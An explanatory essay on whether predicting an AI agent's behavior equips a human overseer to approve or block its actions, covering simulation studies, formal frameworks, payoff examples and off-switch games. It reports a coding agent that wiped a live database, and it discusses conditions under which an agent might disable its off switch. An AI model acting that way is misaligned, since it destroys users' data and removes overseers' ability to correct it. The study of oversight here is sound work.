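# Does predicting an AI's behavior show that an overseer knows enough to approve or override it?

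## What forward simulation tests and what a deference decision asks

Forward simulation is the task of predicting what an AI system will output for a given input. Researchers in explainable AI, the field concerned with making AI behavior understandable to people, use it to test understanding. A person studies a system, or reads explanations of its outputs, and then predicts its outputs on new cases. The simulation score is the share of predictions that are correct. People now hand work to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer. The overseer is the person who decides when to let an agent's action stand. Being able to predict the agent seems useful for that decision, but an overseer can predict an action correctly and still not know whether to allow it, as a small example from database work shows.

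A developer asks a coding agent to rename a field in an application's database from `name` to `fullname`. She has watched the agent handle a dozen similar requests, and she correctly predicts that it will edit the schema (the file that describes the database's tables), generate a migration (a file of commands that changes the tables to match), and propose running the migration. But she doesn't know what the migration will do to the data. In version 6 of the database toolkit Prisma, the default migration for a renamed field creates a new column and drops the old one, along with its data, according to Prisma's *Customizing migrations*. To keep the data, someone has to edit the migration file by hand before running it. If the developer approves the migration because the agent did what she expected, she loses every name in the table. She needed to know how Prisma handles renamed fields, and no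 amount of practice at predicting the agent would have taught her that.

### How a simulation test works

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two kinds of test, building on a 2017 proposal by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the model's output for an altered version of that input. Either test can be run with or without explanations. For the developer, a forward question would be "What will the agent do with the rename request?" A counterfactual question would be "Would the agent still propose the same migration if the table held live customer records?"

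*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a counterfactual test. A model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader should then expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the reader has failed to simulate it, even though "no" is the correct answer. In these tests, the reader is always trying to predict the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) explicitly told participants to predict what the "robot" would say, regardless of what they believed themselves.

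That instruction is hard to enforce, because a person who knows the subject can often score well by just answering the question. Hase and Bansal designed much of their study to prevent this and a few similar problems. They used two small neural networks, one that classified excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from a personal record whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics.

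The forward test had four phases. Participants first studied 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's output but no explanation. They then predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples, which gave a baseline. Next they studied the same 16 examples with explanations, and then they predicted the model's output on the same new inputs again. The simulatability gain is the rise in accuracy from the first round of predictions to the second. The counterfactual test had only the two prediction rounds. In both, participants saw an input, its true label and the model's output, and predicted the model's output on an altered version of the input. The second round added an explanation of the original output.

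Two of the controls are important for interpreting the scores. Hase and Bansal never tested participants on the examples they had explained, because some explanations reveal the model's output. (LIME, a method that approximates the model around one input with a simple weighted sum of features, displays a predicted output.) They also balanced the test items so that the model was right on half and wrong on half. Their review model was correct about 81% of the time, so on ordinary data a participant who judged every review correctly but knew nothing about the model would have scored about 81%. On the balanced items, the same participant would have scored 50%.

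Few of the five explanation methods that Hase and Bansal tried helped under these conditions. LIME raised accuracy on the income task by about 11 percentage points, from a baseline near 71%, with forward and counterfactual items pooled. A method that explains an output by pointing to a similar known case raised counterfactual accuracy by about 9.5 points. No method clearly improved accuracy on forward simulation items alone. The samples were small and the confidence intervals wide, so the study could have missed modest benefits.

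### The deference decision

A deference decision is the overseer's choice between letting the agent's action stand and replacing it with another action or none. It comes in two forms. In case-by-case approval, the overseer sees the proposed action before deciding, as when the developer reads the agent's request to run a migration and answers yes or no. In advance delegation, the overseer grants or withholds permission for a whole class of cases before the agent acts.

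Advance delegation was central to a recent accident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a developer's report that a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wiped a live database on July 28, 2026, while repairing a personal project's schema. The agent ran a Prisma command that compares two versions of a schema, and it entered the live database's address as the address of the "shadow database". Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that a shadow database is a disposable copy, which the tool erases at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt. Prisma dropped all 22 tables, though the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

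The developer had made the deference decision earlier, by giving the agent access to the production database. At that point there was no command to inspect, but a forecast of how the agent would behave with that access, including the mistakes it might make, could have changed the decision. If the agent had instead asked permission for this one command, a forecast would have added nothing, because the command would have been on the screen. The overseer would have needed to know which database the address belonged to and that the tool erases whatever is there.

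Madden works for the company that makes Prisma and is promoting its new version, so the claim that such accidents are "tool failures" rather than agent failures deserves some caution. But the post's comparison of the old and new versions is useful. In older versions, a flag for accepting data loss covered whatever the command destroyed. In the new version, the equivalent flag accepts only the operations listed in the current plan, such as dropping a particular column. An overseer who reads that list learns what the action will do to the data without needing to predict the agent's behavior.

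Experimenters make a similar distinction between kinds of study. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) withheld the AI's output during their forward simulation test because it would have given participants the answer. Studies of human-AI decision-making show participants both the output and the explanation, and measure whether people rely on the output or how well the person and the AI perform together. A forward simulation test therefore hides the output, which an overseer giving case-by-case approval can see.

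Asking a human for approval helps only if the human chooses well. Suppose an agent prepares 100 migrations, 90 of them sound and 10 destructive. Each sound migration that runs is worth 1, each destructive one that runs is worth −5, and each one the overseer stops is worth 0. An agent that runs everything without asking produces 90 − 50 = 40. If it asks first and the overseer approves everything, the total is still 40, minus the time spent asking. An overseer who flips a coin each time lowers the expected total to 20, which is worse than never asking. An overseer who catches 8 of the 10 destructive migrations and wrongly stops 2 of the sound ones raises the total to 88 − 10 = 78.

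All three overseers could score 100% on a test of whether the agent will propose running its migration, because it always does. The difference between 20 and 78 comes entirely from distinguishing destructive migrations from sound ones. A more demanding test might require predicting the exact commands in each file, and a person who could do that would be closer to knowing what those commands destroy. What a score shows therefore depends on how detailed the test requires predictions to be.

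### The case for prediction as a test of understanding

The researchers who rely on simulation tests have good reasons for it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, start from the simple models that people already regard as interpretable. A user can grasp how a linear classifier works and can then work out its output for any input. On their account, to understand the rules a model uses is to be able to apply those rules and predict its output correctly. They call the human participant a "meta-predictor", a predictor of the predictor, and score an explanation method by a ratio:

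Utility = P(ψ_K(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ_0(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the model's output on a new image x, ψ_K(x) is the prediction of a person who trained on K examples with explanations, and ψ_0(x) is the prediction of a person who trained on the same examples without explanations. A value above 1 means the explanations helped. Colin and colleagues deliberately left the image's correct label out of the formula because they wanted to measure only knowledge of the model.

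They tested six methods that highlight the parts of an image that mattered to the model, with 1,150 participants recruited online. Each participant completed three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images, and saw no explanations during the tests. In one scenario, the model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the last round, people trained without explanations correctly predicted its output 63% of the time, compared with 84% for people trained with the best method. Explanations also helped on a leaf classification task that is hard for non-experts. The third scenario tested whether people could understand the model's failures, using two species of fox that it often confused, and no method improved on training without explanations.

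That last result is the discouraging one for an overseer, because knowing when to override a system depends largely on knowing when it fails. But it is evidence against the explanations, not against using prediction as a test. Colin and colleagues suspect that highlighting shows which part of an image the model used but not what it detected there, which is little help when two animals look alike.

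They also criticize Hase and Bansal's procedure, in which every participant predicted first without explanations and then with them. Seeing the same examples a second time might raise scores by itself, which would inflate the gains, so the criticism weakens the two positive results more than the many null ones. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each participant only one condition. They estimated that evaluating a method costs about $50 per scenario, which is cheap for a human study. Even so, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that researchers have begun to replace human participants with language models because human studies scale badly.

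Simulation tests also expose people who only feel that they understand. In the study by Baer and colleagues, 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves, with a highlighted region as the explanation. The experimenters shifted the highlight so that its overlap with the region that mattered ranged from 100% to 55%. The group with the worst highlights averaged 52.5% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, but 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that participants predicted better after explanations they had rated highly. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between how plausible people judged a language model's explanation to be and how accurately it let them infer the model's other answers. An overseer's feeling of understanding is therefore weak evidence that they understand the AI, and a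 prediction test is a fairly easy way to check.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, makes a more theoretical argument. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning, and complete to the extent that it covers the model's behavior. A fully faithful and complete explanation would let its reader predict the model's behavior on new inputs. This property, called simulatability, is therefore necessary for an explanation to be fully faithful and complete.

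Being able to predict a model's behavior may be necessary for understanding it, but it is not sufficient. Mills and colleagues point out that simulatability misses some qualities of a good explanation, such as brevity. They add that an "explanation" consisting of a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, would allow perfect simulation with minimal comprehension. The same example casts doubt on whether prediction is necessary when the reader is a person. Chen and colleagues note that raw weights are perfectly faithful, but humans can hardly use them to predict anything. People may therefore score low on prediction because an explanation is unreadable, even if it is accurate.

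Baer and colleagues found something similar in people. With fully accurate highlights, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the AI's classifications. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule the AI used, while 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have known the rule but lacked words for it, since the shape of an abstract curve is hard to describe. Others may have learned to use the highlights without learning much about the AI.

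Researchers mostly assume that the ability to predict an AI's behavior carries over to decisions about approving or overriding it. Chen and colleagues say that an accurate mental model tells people when and how to use a system without trusting it too much, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) connects simulation tests to knowing when a model is likely to be correct. Both offer the connection as a motivation, and Chen and colleagues list practical uses among the things they did not test. Baer and colleagues are more careful. They grant that success at prediction need not carry over to joint performance with an AI, but call prediction a "minimal requirement" because explanations that cannot support it even in a controlled setting are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. Their experiment could not check this, because the simulated AI was always right and there was never a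 reason to override it.

The developer predicted the migration and still lost her data, which gives us reason to doubt that prediction is enough. A colleague who had never seen the agent before, but who opened the migration file and noticed the command that drops a column, would have correctly refused, so prediction may not be necessary either. These two examples are invented and can't settle the question for overseers in general. Both also involve case-by-case approval, where the overseer can already see the output. Is a high simulation score sufficient for a good deference decision, necessary for one, or neither?

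## When predicting the output helps the decision: a formal account

How much a correct prediction is worth to an overseer depends on whether they already know the right answer, and on whether they can already see the agent's output. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, built a formal framework around these two conditions. It applies to classification, where a model assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, and it starts from three functions of an input x:

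- f(x) is the right answer.
- g(x) is the model's answer.
- z(x) is the error indicator, which equals 1 when f(x) and g(x) differ and 0 when they match.

These functions do not depend on anyone watching the model. A person who watches it has an approximation of each, written f_H, g_H and z_H. Forward simulation tests how well g_H matches g. Asking people for the right answer tests how well f_H matches f, and asking them whether the model has made a mistake tests how well z_H matches z. Chen, Feng and colleagues reviewed 32 studies and could place every quantitative measure of understanding they knew of under one of the three functions. For example, they classed the experiments by Colin and colleagues as measuring g alone.

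In the database example, x is the rename request and the state of the database, g(x) is the migration the agent proposes, and f(x) is a migration that keeps the names. The developer's g_H was accurate, but she needed z to make the decision, and her z_H was 0 when the true z was 1.

### Emulation and discovery tasks

In an emulation task, the person knows f perfectly, so f_H and f agree on every input. Sorting articles by topic is a typical case, because people's own judgments supply the correct labels. In a discovery task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews or predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, the person doesn't know f. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey, distinguishes the two by where the right answers come from, and counts a task as emulation when human decision-makers provide them.

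In oversight, whether a task counts as discovery or emulation depends partly on the overseer. Renaming a database field was a discovery task for the developer, but it would be close to an emulation task for a colleague who knew how Prisma handles renamed fields. Chen, Feng and colleagues treat the two categories as ends of a spectrum.

They then ask whether the person can see the model's output. When only two answers are possible, it's easy to work out what an overseer needs in each of the four combinations:

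| | Output hidden | Output shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer knows the right answer** | Judges the error correctly exactly when the forecast is correct | Finds every error by comparing the two answers |
| **Overseer doesn't know the right answer** | Can forecast correctly and still misjudge the error | Judges the error correctly exactly when their own answer is correct |

A simulation score measures knowledge of errors only in the top left cell, where an overseer with good task knowledge is deciding whether to delegate in advance. Case-by-case approval belongs in the right-hand column, where the overseer has no output left to predict.

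### Two theorems about explanations

Chen, Feng and colleagues use the framework to work out what an explanation can add. They consider explanations computed from g alone, such as a list of the words that most influenced a classification. Their first theorem concerns a person who can't see the output, and it holds that such an explanation can improve the person's prediction of g(x). The proof is short:

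1. Without an explanation, the person's forecast depends on the input and on what they already believe. The model's output depends on the input and on g.
2. Nothing carries information from g to the person. If someone swapped the model for one that gave the opposite answer, the forecast would stay the same.
3. The explanation comes from g, so swapping the model can change the explanation too.
4. A person who reads the explanation therefore has a signal that varies with the output, and can use it to make a better forecast.

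The theorem gives an upper bound because it assumes a reader who rationally uses the available information. It is compatible with Hase and Bansal's finding that most explanation methods didn't measurably help real people.

The second theorem concerns a person who can see the output. In that case, an explanation from g alone can't improve their knowledge of f or z beyond what the output already provides, unless they bring task knowledge of their own. The proof takes the two kinds of task in turn:

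1. In an emulation task, the person compares g(x) with the right answer and knows z(x) at once. There is nothing left to improve.
2. In a discovery task, the explanation can carry information about the right answer only if g contains that information.
3. The framework assumes that g(x) is the best answer g can give for x. The explanation therefore can't point to a better one.
4. With two possible answers, g(x) and z(x) together determine f(x). If the model answers "yes" and is wrong, the right answer is "no". An explanation that exposed the model's errors would therefore reveal better answers, which step 3 rules out.

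Chen, Feng and colleagues illustrate both theorems with an alien who understands no human language, watching a model sort articles by topic. If the explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that this string of symbols goes with the label "sports" and can predict the model's labels better. But the alien still doesn't know what sports are, so it can't tell whether the label is right. A corollary is that in discovery tasks, a model and a person without task knowledge can't do better together than the better of the two does alone.

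People usually know more than the alien, and in the framework an explanation can work with that knowledge in two ways. It can bring out what they already know about errors, as when a judge distrusts a prediction of reoffending after seeing that it relied on race. It can also teach them something new about the task. The paper illustrates both with a model that detects fake hotel reviews and gives weight to the word "Chicago". This looks like a mistake, but the word may be informative, because the hotels in the dataset were in Chicago and people who invent a review tend to leave out specific details such as the neighborhood. A reader who rejected the model's answer because of "Chicago" could be overriding a correct prediction.

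Chen, Feng and colleagues also asked 242 people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw the person's age and education, a model's prediction, and a highlight on whichever feature had supposedly mattered more. For 106 of them, the experimenters renamed the features "A" and "B", which removed most of the knowledge they could use. This group agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real labels. Participants who saw the real labels and had stated beforehand that education matters more than age and that income rises with both agreed with the same predictions 91% of the time when the highlight was on education and 84% when it was on age. The experimenters made up the predictions and measured agreement instead of accuracy, so the results show that task knowledge changes how people use explanations, but not that it improves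 their decisions.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove a related result about the opposite kind of reader, an ideal reasoner who knows how inputs, outputs and right answers are related and draws every valid inference. If an explanation is a fixed function of the input and the output, this reader could work it out unaided, so receiving it can't improve their decisions. Such explanations are therefore useless both to a reader who knows nothing about the task and to one who can already infer everything. Real overseers are between these extremes, and an explanation may help them by making information easier to extract, for instance by pointing to the one line in a long file that drops a column.

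### Explanations that state facts

Language models can describe both themselves and the world, which gives an overseer ways around the second theorem. Suppose the developer asks the agent to justify its migration, and it answers that the migration will drop the `name` column and create an empty `fullname` column. The answer is still a product of g, but she can check it against the migration file. If the two match, she knows what will happen to her data. She also knows that she wants to keep the names, so she can conclude that z = 1. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the file is a source of information outside g and her wish to keep the names is task knowledge. If she couldn't check the answer, she would be closer to the alien's position.

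Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. In one of their examples, an AI judges whether a maze has a route to the exit. Finding a route may take a long search, but if the AI draws one, a person can check it quickly by following it. The person didn't know the answer in advance, so this is a discovery task. The drawing helps because they know what counts as a valid route. (If the drawn route runs through a wall, another route may still exist.) An overseer can therefore need much less than knowledge of f, only enough task knowledge to recognize a right answer from the evidence for it.

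Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can help without verifying anything. A general warning that a model is often unreliable doesn't show whether the model is right in a particular case, but it may lead people to make better use of information the model lacks. Chen, Feng and colleagues similarly recommend building facts about errors into the explanation, such as that the review model is 90% accurate when it relies on the word "Chicago".

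Experiments give some support to the view that being able to check matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found that a language model's justifications made people less likely to catch wrong answers, while passages retrieved from the source worked about as well as the full text. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations that quoted the evidence did not increase reliance on wrong advice. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found that arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones on problems chosen to be too hard for them to verify. However, a second model wrote those arguments, so they didn't come from g alone.

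The assumption that g(x) is the best answer g can give is also doubtful for language models. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small open-weight models about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They trained a simple classifier to use the models' internal activations to judge whether an answer was right. It ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than any score they derived from the models' output probabilities, with an average relative gap of 40%. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

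A readout like this could warn even an overseer with no task knowledge of their own that the answer on the screen is probably wrong. It isn't a clean counterexample to the theorem, because the researchers trained the classifier on answers already marked right or wrong, which adds information about f from outside the model. The gap also varied from 14% for one model to 57% for another, so it may be quite different in current systems.

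Finally, Chen, Feng and colleagues limit their framework to classification and leave open-ended output to future work. Agents mostly produce open-ended output, and several actions may be acceptable for the same request. A natural adjustment is to set z(x) to 0 whenever the agent's action is one of the acceptable ones. Knowing z then no longer reveals f. For example, an overseer who recognizes that a migration is destructive knows enough to block it, but may not know how to write a better one.

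### One hundred jobs

In the earlier example of 100 migrations, the overseers differed only in how well they judged the agent's proposals. In this example, they also differ in how well they forecast what the agent will do. An agent handles 100 jobs, proceeding on 80 and holding the other 20. Of the 80, 72 are good and worth 1 each, and 8 are harmful and worth −20 each. Jobs that the agent holds or the overseer blocks are worth 0. The overseer gives case-by-case approval.

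Suppose one overseer forecasts perfectly but can't tell good jobs from harmful ones, so all 80 proposals look equally risky to them. Approving them all would earn 72 − 160 = −88, so their best option is to block everything. Another overseer forecasts at chance but reviews the proposed jobs, catching 6 of the 8 harmful ones and wrongly blocking 8 good ones.

| Overseer | Approves | Total |
|---|---|---|
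| Approves everything | 72 good, 8 harmful | 72 − 160 = −88 |
| Forecasts perfectly, can't tell good from harmful | none | 0 |
| Forecasts at chance, catches most harmful jobs | 64 good, 2 harmful | 64 − 40 = 24 |
| Recognizes every harmful job | 72 good | 72 |

Guo and colleagues define the value of information as the best expected payoff with the information minus the best expected payoff without it. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the idea back at least to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments. Without any information about individual jobs, the best choice is to block everything, which has an expected payoff of 0. A perfect forecast doesn't change that choice, so it is worth 0. The other overseer's judgment is worth 24.

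One harmful job cancels out 20 good ones, so approving a job does more good than harm on average only if its chance of being harmful is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. Across all 80 proposals, that chance is 10%. The overseer who catches most of the harmful jobs approves 66 jobs, of which 3% are harmful, and blocks 14, of which 43% are harmful, so the approved group is below the threshold and the blocked group is above it.

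Some knowledge of errors may still be too little to be useful. An overseer who caught 4 of the 8 harmful jobs and never blocked a good one would earn 72 − 80 = −8, and would do better to block everything. Accuracy is a poor measure here too, since approving all 80 jobs is right 90% of the time but loses 88, while the overseer who earns 24 is right only 87.5% of the time.

The advice in the proof of the second theorem, that a person with no task knowledge should follow the model, also depends on the payoffs. It makes sense if all mistakes are equally bad and the model is usually right, but in this example following the model is the worst policy in the table.

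The theorem also has a gap when harm carries a large penalty. Suppose the model's confidence sorted the 80 jobs into the same groups of 66 and 14. Most jobs in both groups are good, so "proceed" is still the best single answer for every job, and the assumption about g(x) still holds. But an explanation that revealed the confidence would let an overseer with no task knowledge earn 24 instead of 0. To avoid this, the theorem has to count the model's confidence as part of the output the overseer already sees. Language models' confidence may not often be this informative. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found that adding hedges to a model's least confident answers barely helped raters judge them.

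### Permission set in advance

Now suppose the overseer must set the agent's permissions before it starts. The overseer knows that 10 of the 100 jobs belong to a dangerous class, such as jobs that write to a live database, where the agent will do harm if it proceeds. This class contains all 8 jobs where the agent would proceed and do harm, plus 2 that it would hold.

An overseer who correctly forecasts that the agent will proceed on these jobs withholds permission for the class and gets 72. An overseer who wrongly expects the agent to hold all 10 may see no need for a restriction, grant permission for everything, and get −88. Both have the same task knowledge, and the difference of 160 comes from the forecast.

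This case is in the top left cell of the earlier table. The overseer knows that the right answer for these jobs is to hold them, but doesn't yet know what the agent will do. Debugging is similar. Chen, Feng and colleagues point out that developers often know what a model should output, so an explanation that helps them predict the model's output also helps them find its errors.

The difference of 160 overstates the forecast's value, though. Blocked jobs earn 0, so a cautious overseer could also earn 72 by withholding permission for the dangerous class without forecasting anything. By the measure Guo and colleagues use, the forecast has value only if the overseer loses something by withholding permission.

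Suppose withholding permission lowers the payoff by 10, because someone has to set up and maintain separate access rules. Withholding it then yields 62 whatever the agent would have done. Granting it yields 72 if the agent would hold all 10 jobs and −88 if it would proceed on 8 of them. An overseer who thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent would proceed expects 0.95 × 72 − 0.05 × 88 = 64 from granting permission, so they grant it. With a perfect forecast, they could withhold permission only when necessary and would expect 0.95 × 72 + 0.05 × 62 = 71.5, so the forecast is worth 7.5.

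If the overseer thinks the chance is 50%, they will withhold permission by default. The forecast is then worth 5, because half the time it shows that withholding is unnecessary. At 99%, it is worth only 0.1. Its value peaks at about 9.4 when the chance is 6.25%, where granting and withholding permission look equally good. A forecast is therefore most useful when the overseer is nearly undecided about granting permission, and it becomes almost useless once they are sure what the agent will do.

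In each case, the overseer also has to know that the class is dangerous, and the calculation assumes that the agent has no private information about which jobs are safe. An overseer who learned that the agent would proceed on 8 of the 10 jobs, but didn't know the class was dangerous, would have no reason to stop it. Fok and Weld give the example of experienced photographers, who often override a camera's automatic exposure in snowy landscapes because they know it can go wrong there. They can do this before the camera takes a picture, but they have to know both how the camera behaves in snow and what a good exposure looks like.

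### Test items that separate the two abilities

If an agent's harmful actions always look different from its good ones, a person could pass an oversight test either by learning the agent's habits or by understanding the consequences. A test can distinguish these abilities by using two kinds of matched pairs.

In a same-action pair, the agent does the same thing in both cases, but the consequences differ. For example, it might propose dropping a column and creating a new one, first in an empty table and then in a table holding the only copy of customers' names. The overseer sees each proposal and approves or blocks it. The migration is harmless in the first case and destructive in the second. An overseer who can only predict the agent's action has no basis for treating the two differently. If they approve each proposal independently with probability p, they get both right with probability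 p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

In a same-consequence pair, the agent acts differently in the two cases, but the result is the same. For one request, it renames the column in place, and for the other, it adds a new column, copies the data across and drops the old one. Both methods keep the names. The overseer has to predict which method the agent will use for each request, and knowing that both are safe doesn't help. Someone who knows the task but not the agent therefore gets both predictions right at most 25% of the time.

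| Overseer | Same-action pairs: approve or block? | Same-consequence pairs: which action? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the agent perfectly, has no task knowledge | at most 25% | 100% |
| Has full task knowledge, can't predict the agent | 100% | at most 25% |

If a test asks both questions about the same item, the forecast has to come first. The two members of a pair should appear far apart, because a person who knew that exactly one of two migrations was destructive could get both right half the time by guessing. People could also learn to rely on superficial cues, such as the word "production" if it appeared in every harmful case and no safe one. Irons and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by editing the wrong answers in their study to match the right ones in format and level of detail.

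Same-action pairs are the counterpart of Hase and Bansal's balanced items, because they keep skill at simulation from raising the decision score.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish simulatability from what they call error verifiability, which is how well a model's justification lets a reader judge whether its answer is right. Their measure groups answers by whether the answer is right and whether raters judge it correctly without the justification, then weights the four groups equally. A reader who accepts every answer therefore scores only 50%, however often the model is right.

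Weighting the two kinds of job equally is an improvement, but it still ignores how much each kind of mistake loses. The overseer who catches 4 of the 8 harmful jobs and approves every good one averages 75% across the two kinds, yet still loses 8. A test meant to inform a deference decision should therefore also report the payoff the person's choices would have produced.

Advance delegation needs a different kind of pair. The overseer sees descriptions of two classes of jobs that are equally dangerous if the agent proceeds, and sets permissions for each, with a small penalty for every restriction. The agent would proceed in one class and hold in the other, so the best choice is to restrict only the class where it would proceed. To make that choice on the basis of what they know, the overseer must be able to predict the agent and also know the danger. Without the prediction they have no basis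 for treating the classes differently, and without knowing the danger they have no reason to restrict either.

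## When the agent knows more than the overseer: results from off-switch games

The example of permissions set in advance assumed that the agent has no private information about which jobs are safe. Real agents often have some, as when a coding agent may have read files its overseer never opened. AI researchers have modeled this as a game in which an agent can act on its own or ask first. The solutions show what the overseer has to know for asking to be worthwhile.

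### Why deferring pays the agent

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an AI system would have reason to let a human switch it off. Their game has two players, a robot and a human, who correspond to the agent and the overseer. It runs as follows:

1. The agent has one action available, a. The action is worth U_a to the overseer, and U_a may be positive or negative. The overseer knows its value, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it.
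2. The agent moves first. It can carry out the action at once, announce the action and wait for a response (written w(a)), or switch itself off (s).
3. If the agent waits, the overseer either allows the action or switches the agent off.
4. Both players get the same payoff, which is U_a if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't.

| | Overseer switches the agent off | Overseer allows the action |
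|---|---|---|
| **Agent waits, w(a)** | 0 | U_a |
| **Agent acts at once, a** | U_a | U_a |
| **Agent switches itself off, s** | 0 | 0 |

The overseer's choice matters only in the first row. Write π(U_a) for the probability that the overseer allows an action worth U_a. The agent's incentive to wait is then

Δ = E[π(U_a) · U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}

where E is the average over the agent's uncertainty. The first term is the expected payoff from waiting, and the second is the better of acting at once and switching off. The agent should wait when Δ is positive.

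A rational overseer allows the action when U_a is at least 0 and blocks it otherwise. Waiting then collects every gain and avoids every loss, and the formula becomes

Δ = min{E[U_a | U_a > 0] · P(U_a > 0), E[−U_a | U_a < 0] · P(U_a < 0)}

Δ is the smaller of two amounts: the gains that waiting collects and switching off would miss, and the losses that waiting avoids and acting at once would incur. Neither can be negative, so waiting for a rational overseer is never worse than switching off or acting at once. It is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

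In the earlier example of 100 migrations, acting at once yields 0.4 per migration. An overseer who never makes a mistake would raise that to 0.9, a Δ of 0.5. For the overseer who caught 8 of the 10 destructive migrations, Δ is 0.38, and for the one who flipped a coin, it is −0.2.

Deferring benefits the agent because the overseer's choice carries information about the sign of U_a. The formula does not measure how well the overseer can predict the agent. An overseer could forecast everything the agent does but allow each action with a fixed probability p, regardless of its value. Waiting would yield p × E[U_a], which is never more than the better of acting at once and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this argument about a human who chooses at random, and they distinguish a switch-off that depends on U_a from a random failure such as a lightning strike.

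*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any belief the agent might hold and any pattern of human error. It showed that five quantities determine the agent's best choice, none of which is how accurately the human predicts the agent's behavior: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each of those two cases.

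The overseer in this game approves actions case by case, since the agent announces its action first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that people usually get some chance to watch a robot and learn what it may do, which helps them decide whether to switch it off, but they leave uncertainty about the robot's plans to future work.

They do allow for mistakes. Their "noisily rational" overseer errs more often when less is at stake, and the agent's belief about U_a is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to wait becomes

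Δ = σ² · E[π′(U_a)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the overseer overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is large when the agent is very uncertain and approvals respond strongly to value. The second term is the loss that overruling would cause if it were unrelated to value. If approval doesn't become more likely as the value rises, the agent gains nothing by asking.

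Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. A toddler who makes the trip every weekday might predict the car's turns and stops quite well, but would still not know whether something was wrong with the driving.

Later papers keep most of these conditions. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an agent never disables its switch when the human is fully rational, but when the human is less rational, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' caveat that an agent able to find out U_a in some other way may do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide.

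### The File Deletion Game

The original game assumes that the overseer knows exactly what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In this version, the action's value depends on the state of the world, and each player sees only part of that state. As before, the agent can act, wait or shut down, the overseer can allow or block an action the agent has announced, and both players receive the same payoff. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest average payoff.

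Their main example is about deleting files. The overseer's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the overseer knows which. The agent obtains some code to delete the files. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the agent knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

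| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer. Legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

Suppose the agent always waits. If the overseer is on version 1.0, running the code yields either +3 or −5, which averages −1, so she blocks it and the pair earns 0. If she is on version 2.0, running it yields either −1 or +5, which averages +2, so she allows it. Each version comes up half the time, so the pair earns ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 on average.

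This overseer can predict the agent perfectly because it always waits. If she also knew the code type, she would allow the code in the two cases where it works and block it in the other two, and the pair would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the maximum in this game. Learning the code type would not improve her forecast of the agent, which was already perfect, so the whole improvement in earnings comes from knowing a fact about the code.

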